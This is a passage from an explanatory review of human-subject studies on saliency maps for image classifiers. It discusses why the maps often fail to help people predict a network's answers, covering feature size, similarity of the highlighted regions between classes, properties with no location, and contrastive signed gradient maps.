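People described the networks in terms of legs, tails and backgrounds, but a gradient map has a separate value for each pixel. Colin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch matters more when the network relies on something large. A patch of snow may appear on the map as scattered dots, and a reader can't tell whether the network responds to the whole patch or to a complicated combination of small details. The veins of a leaf are already thin, so similar dots may be easier to interpret there.

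The results fit this idea. Grad-CAM and occlusion, which both produce coarse maps, had the highest scores for huskies and wolves, while the raw gradient and SmoothGrad had the highest for leaves. However, the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and the leaf scores for the raw gradient and Grad-CAM differ by only 0.03. The two tasks also differ in many ways besides feature size. To test the idea properly, one could train networks to rely on a marking of known size, vary only that size and ask people to predict the networks' answers.

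Larger or named units may not be enough to help people either. Every feature in the Airbnb study had a name participants could understand, but people often did no better with real explanations than with random ones.

### Where the network looks and what it uses

A map may mark a fox's ear without showing whether the network uses the ear's shape, colour or texture. Colin and colleagues think this is the main reason maps didn't help people with the fox images. If the marked areas look almost the same in both classes, knowing where they are doesn't help a person tell the classes apart.

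Colin and colleagues tested this by comparing the highest-ranked areas of one class with those of the other, using software that approximates human judgements of similarity. For the raw gradient, the similarity was 0.304 for huskies and wolves, 0.334 for leaves and 0.378 for foxes. Across all the methods and tasks, greater similarity was associated with less useful maps. They suggest that beyond a certain level of similarity, maps may stop being useful.

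Integrated gradients on leaves are an exception in the study's own data. The marked areas had a similarity of 0.411, higher than for any method on the foxes, but the maps still helped people significantly. The correlation also comes from only three tasks, so anything else that made the fox task hard could have produced it. The explanation is plausible and has some support, but the study did not test whether giving people the missing information improved their predictions.

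Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that some image properties have no location. A network may miss a horse because the whole photograph is dark or has low contrast, and no set of bright pixels in a map can show this. They suspect that maps may lead people to overlook such properties. Their participants mentioned colour and background less often when they had maps, but the study didn't test whether this made their predictions worse.

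### What would change the answer

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers misinterpret maps because it is unclear which comparison between classes a map is about. Fur texture may help a network distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it chose a dog over a cat. The paper proposes evaluating a map for a given comparison by measuring how the gap between the two classes' probabilities changes as the marked pixels are blacked out. This tests whether the map is right about the network, so it can't show that people would understand the map better.

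When the network failed to detect an animal, the maps in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues usually highlighted very little. They could not show which missing features the network would have needed to detect it. Even when a map highlights a feature, it doesn't show how much the score would fall without that feature.

The study by Nguyen and colleagues indirectly supports the idea that people need something to compare. On ImageNet, seeing similar training images helped people reject a wrong answer when the photograph clearly differed from real examples of the predicted class. But training images differ from heat maps in many other ways, and they didn't help with altered photographs of dogs, where the breeds looked too similar.

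A gradient contains some information about what would change the network's answer. However, Colin et al. and Adebayo et al. showed people the size of the gradient without its sign, and Colin et al.'s maps explained a single logit. A signed map of the difference between the kit fox and red fox logits would show which small changes favour kit fox over red fox. We don't yet know whether people could use such a map to predict the network's answers. They would have to combine thousands of tiny effects, and a new photograph of a fox differs from the old one by far more than the small changes a gradient describes.
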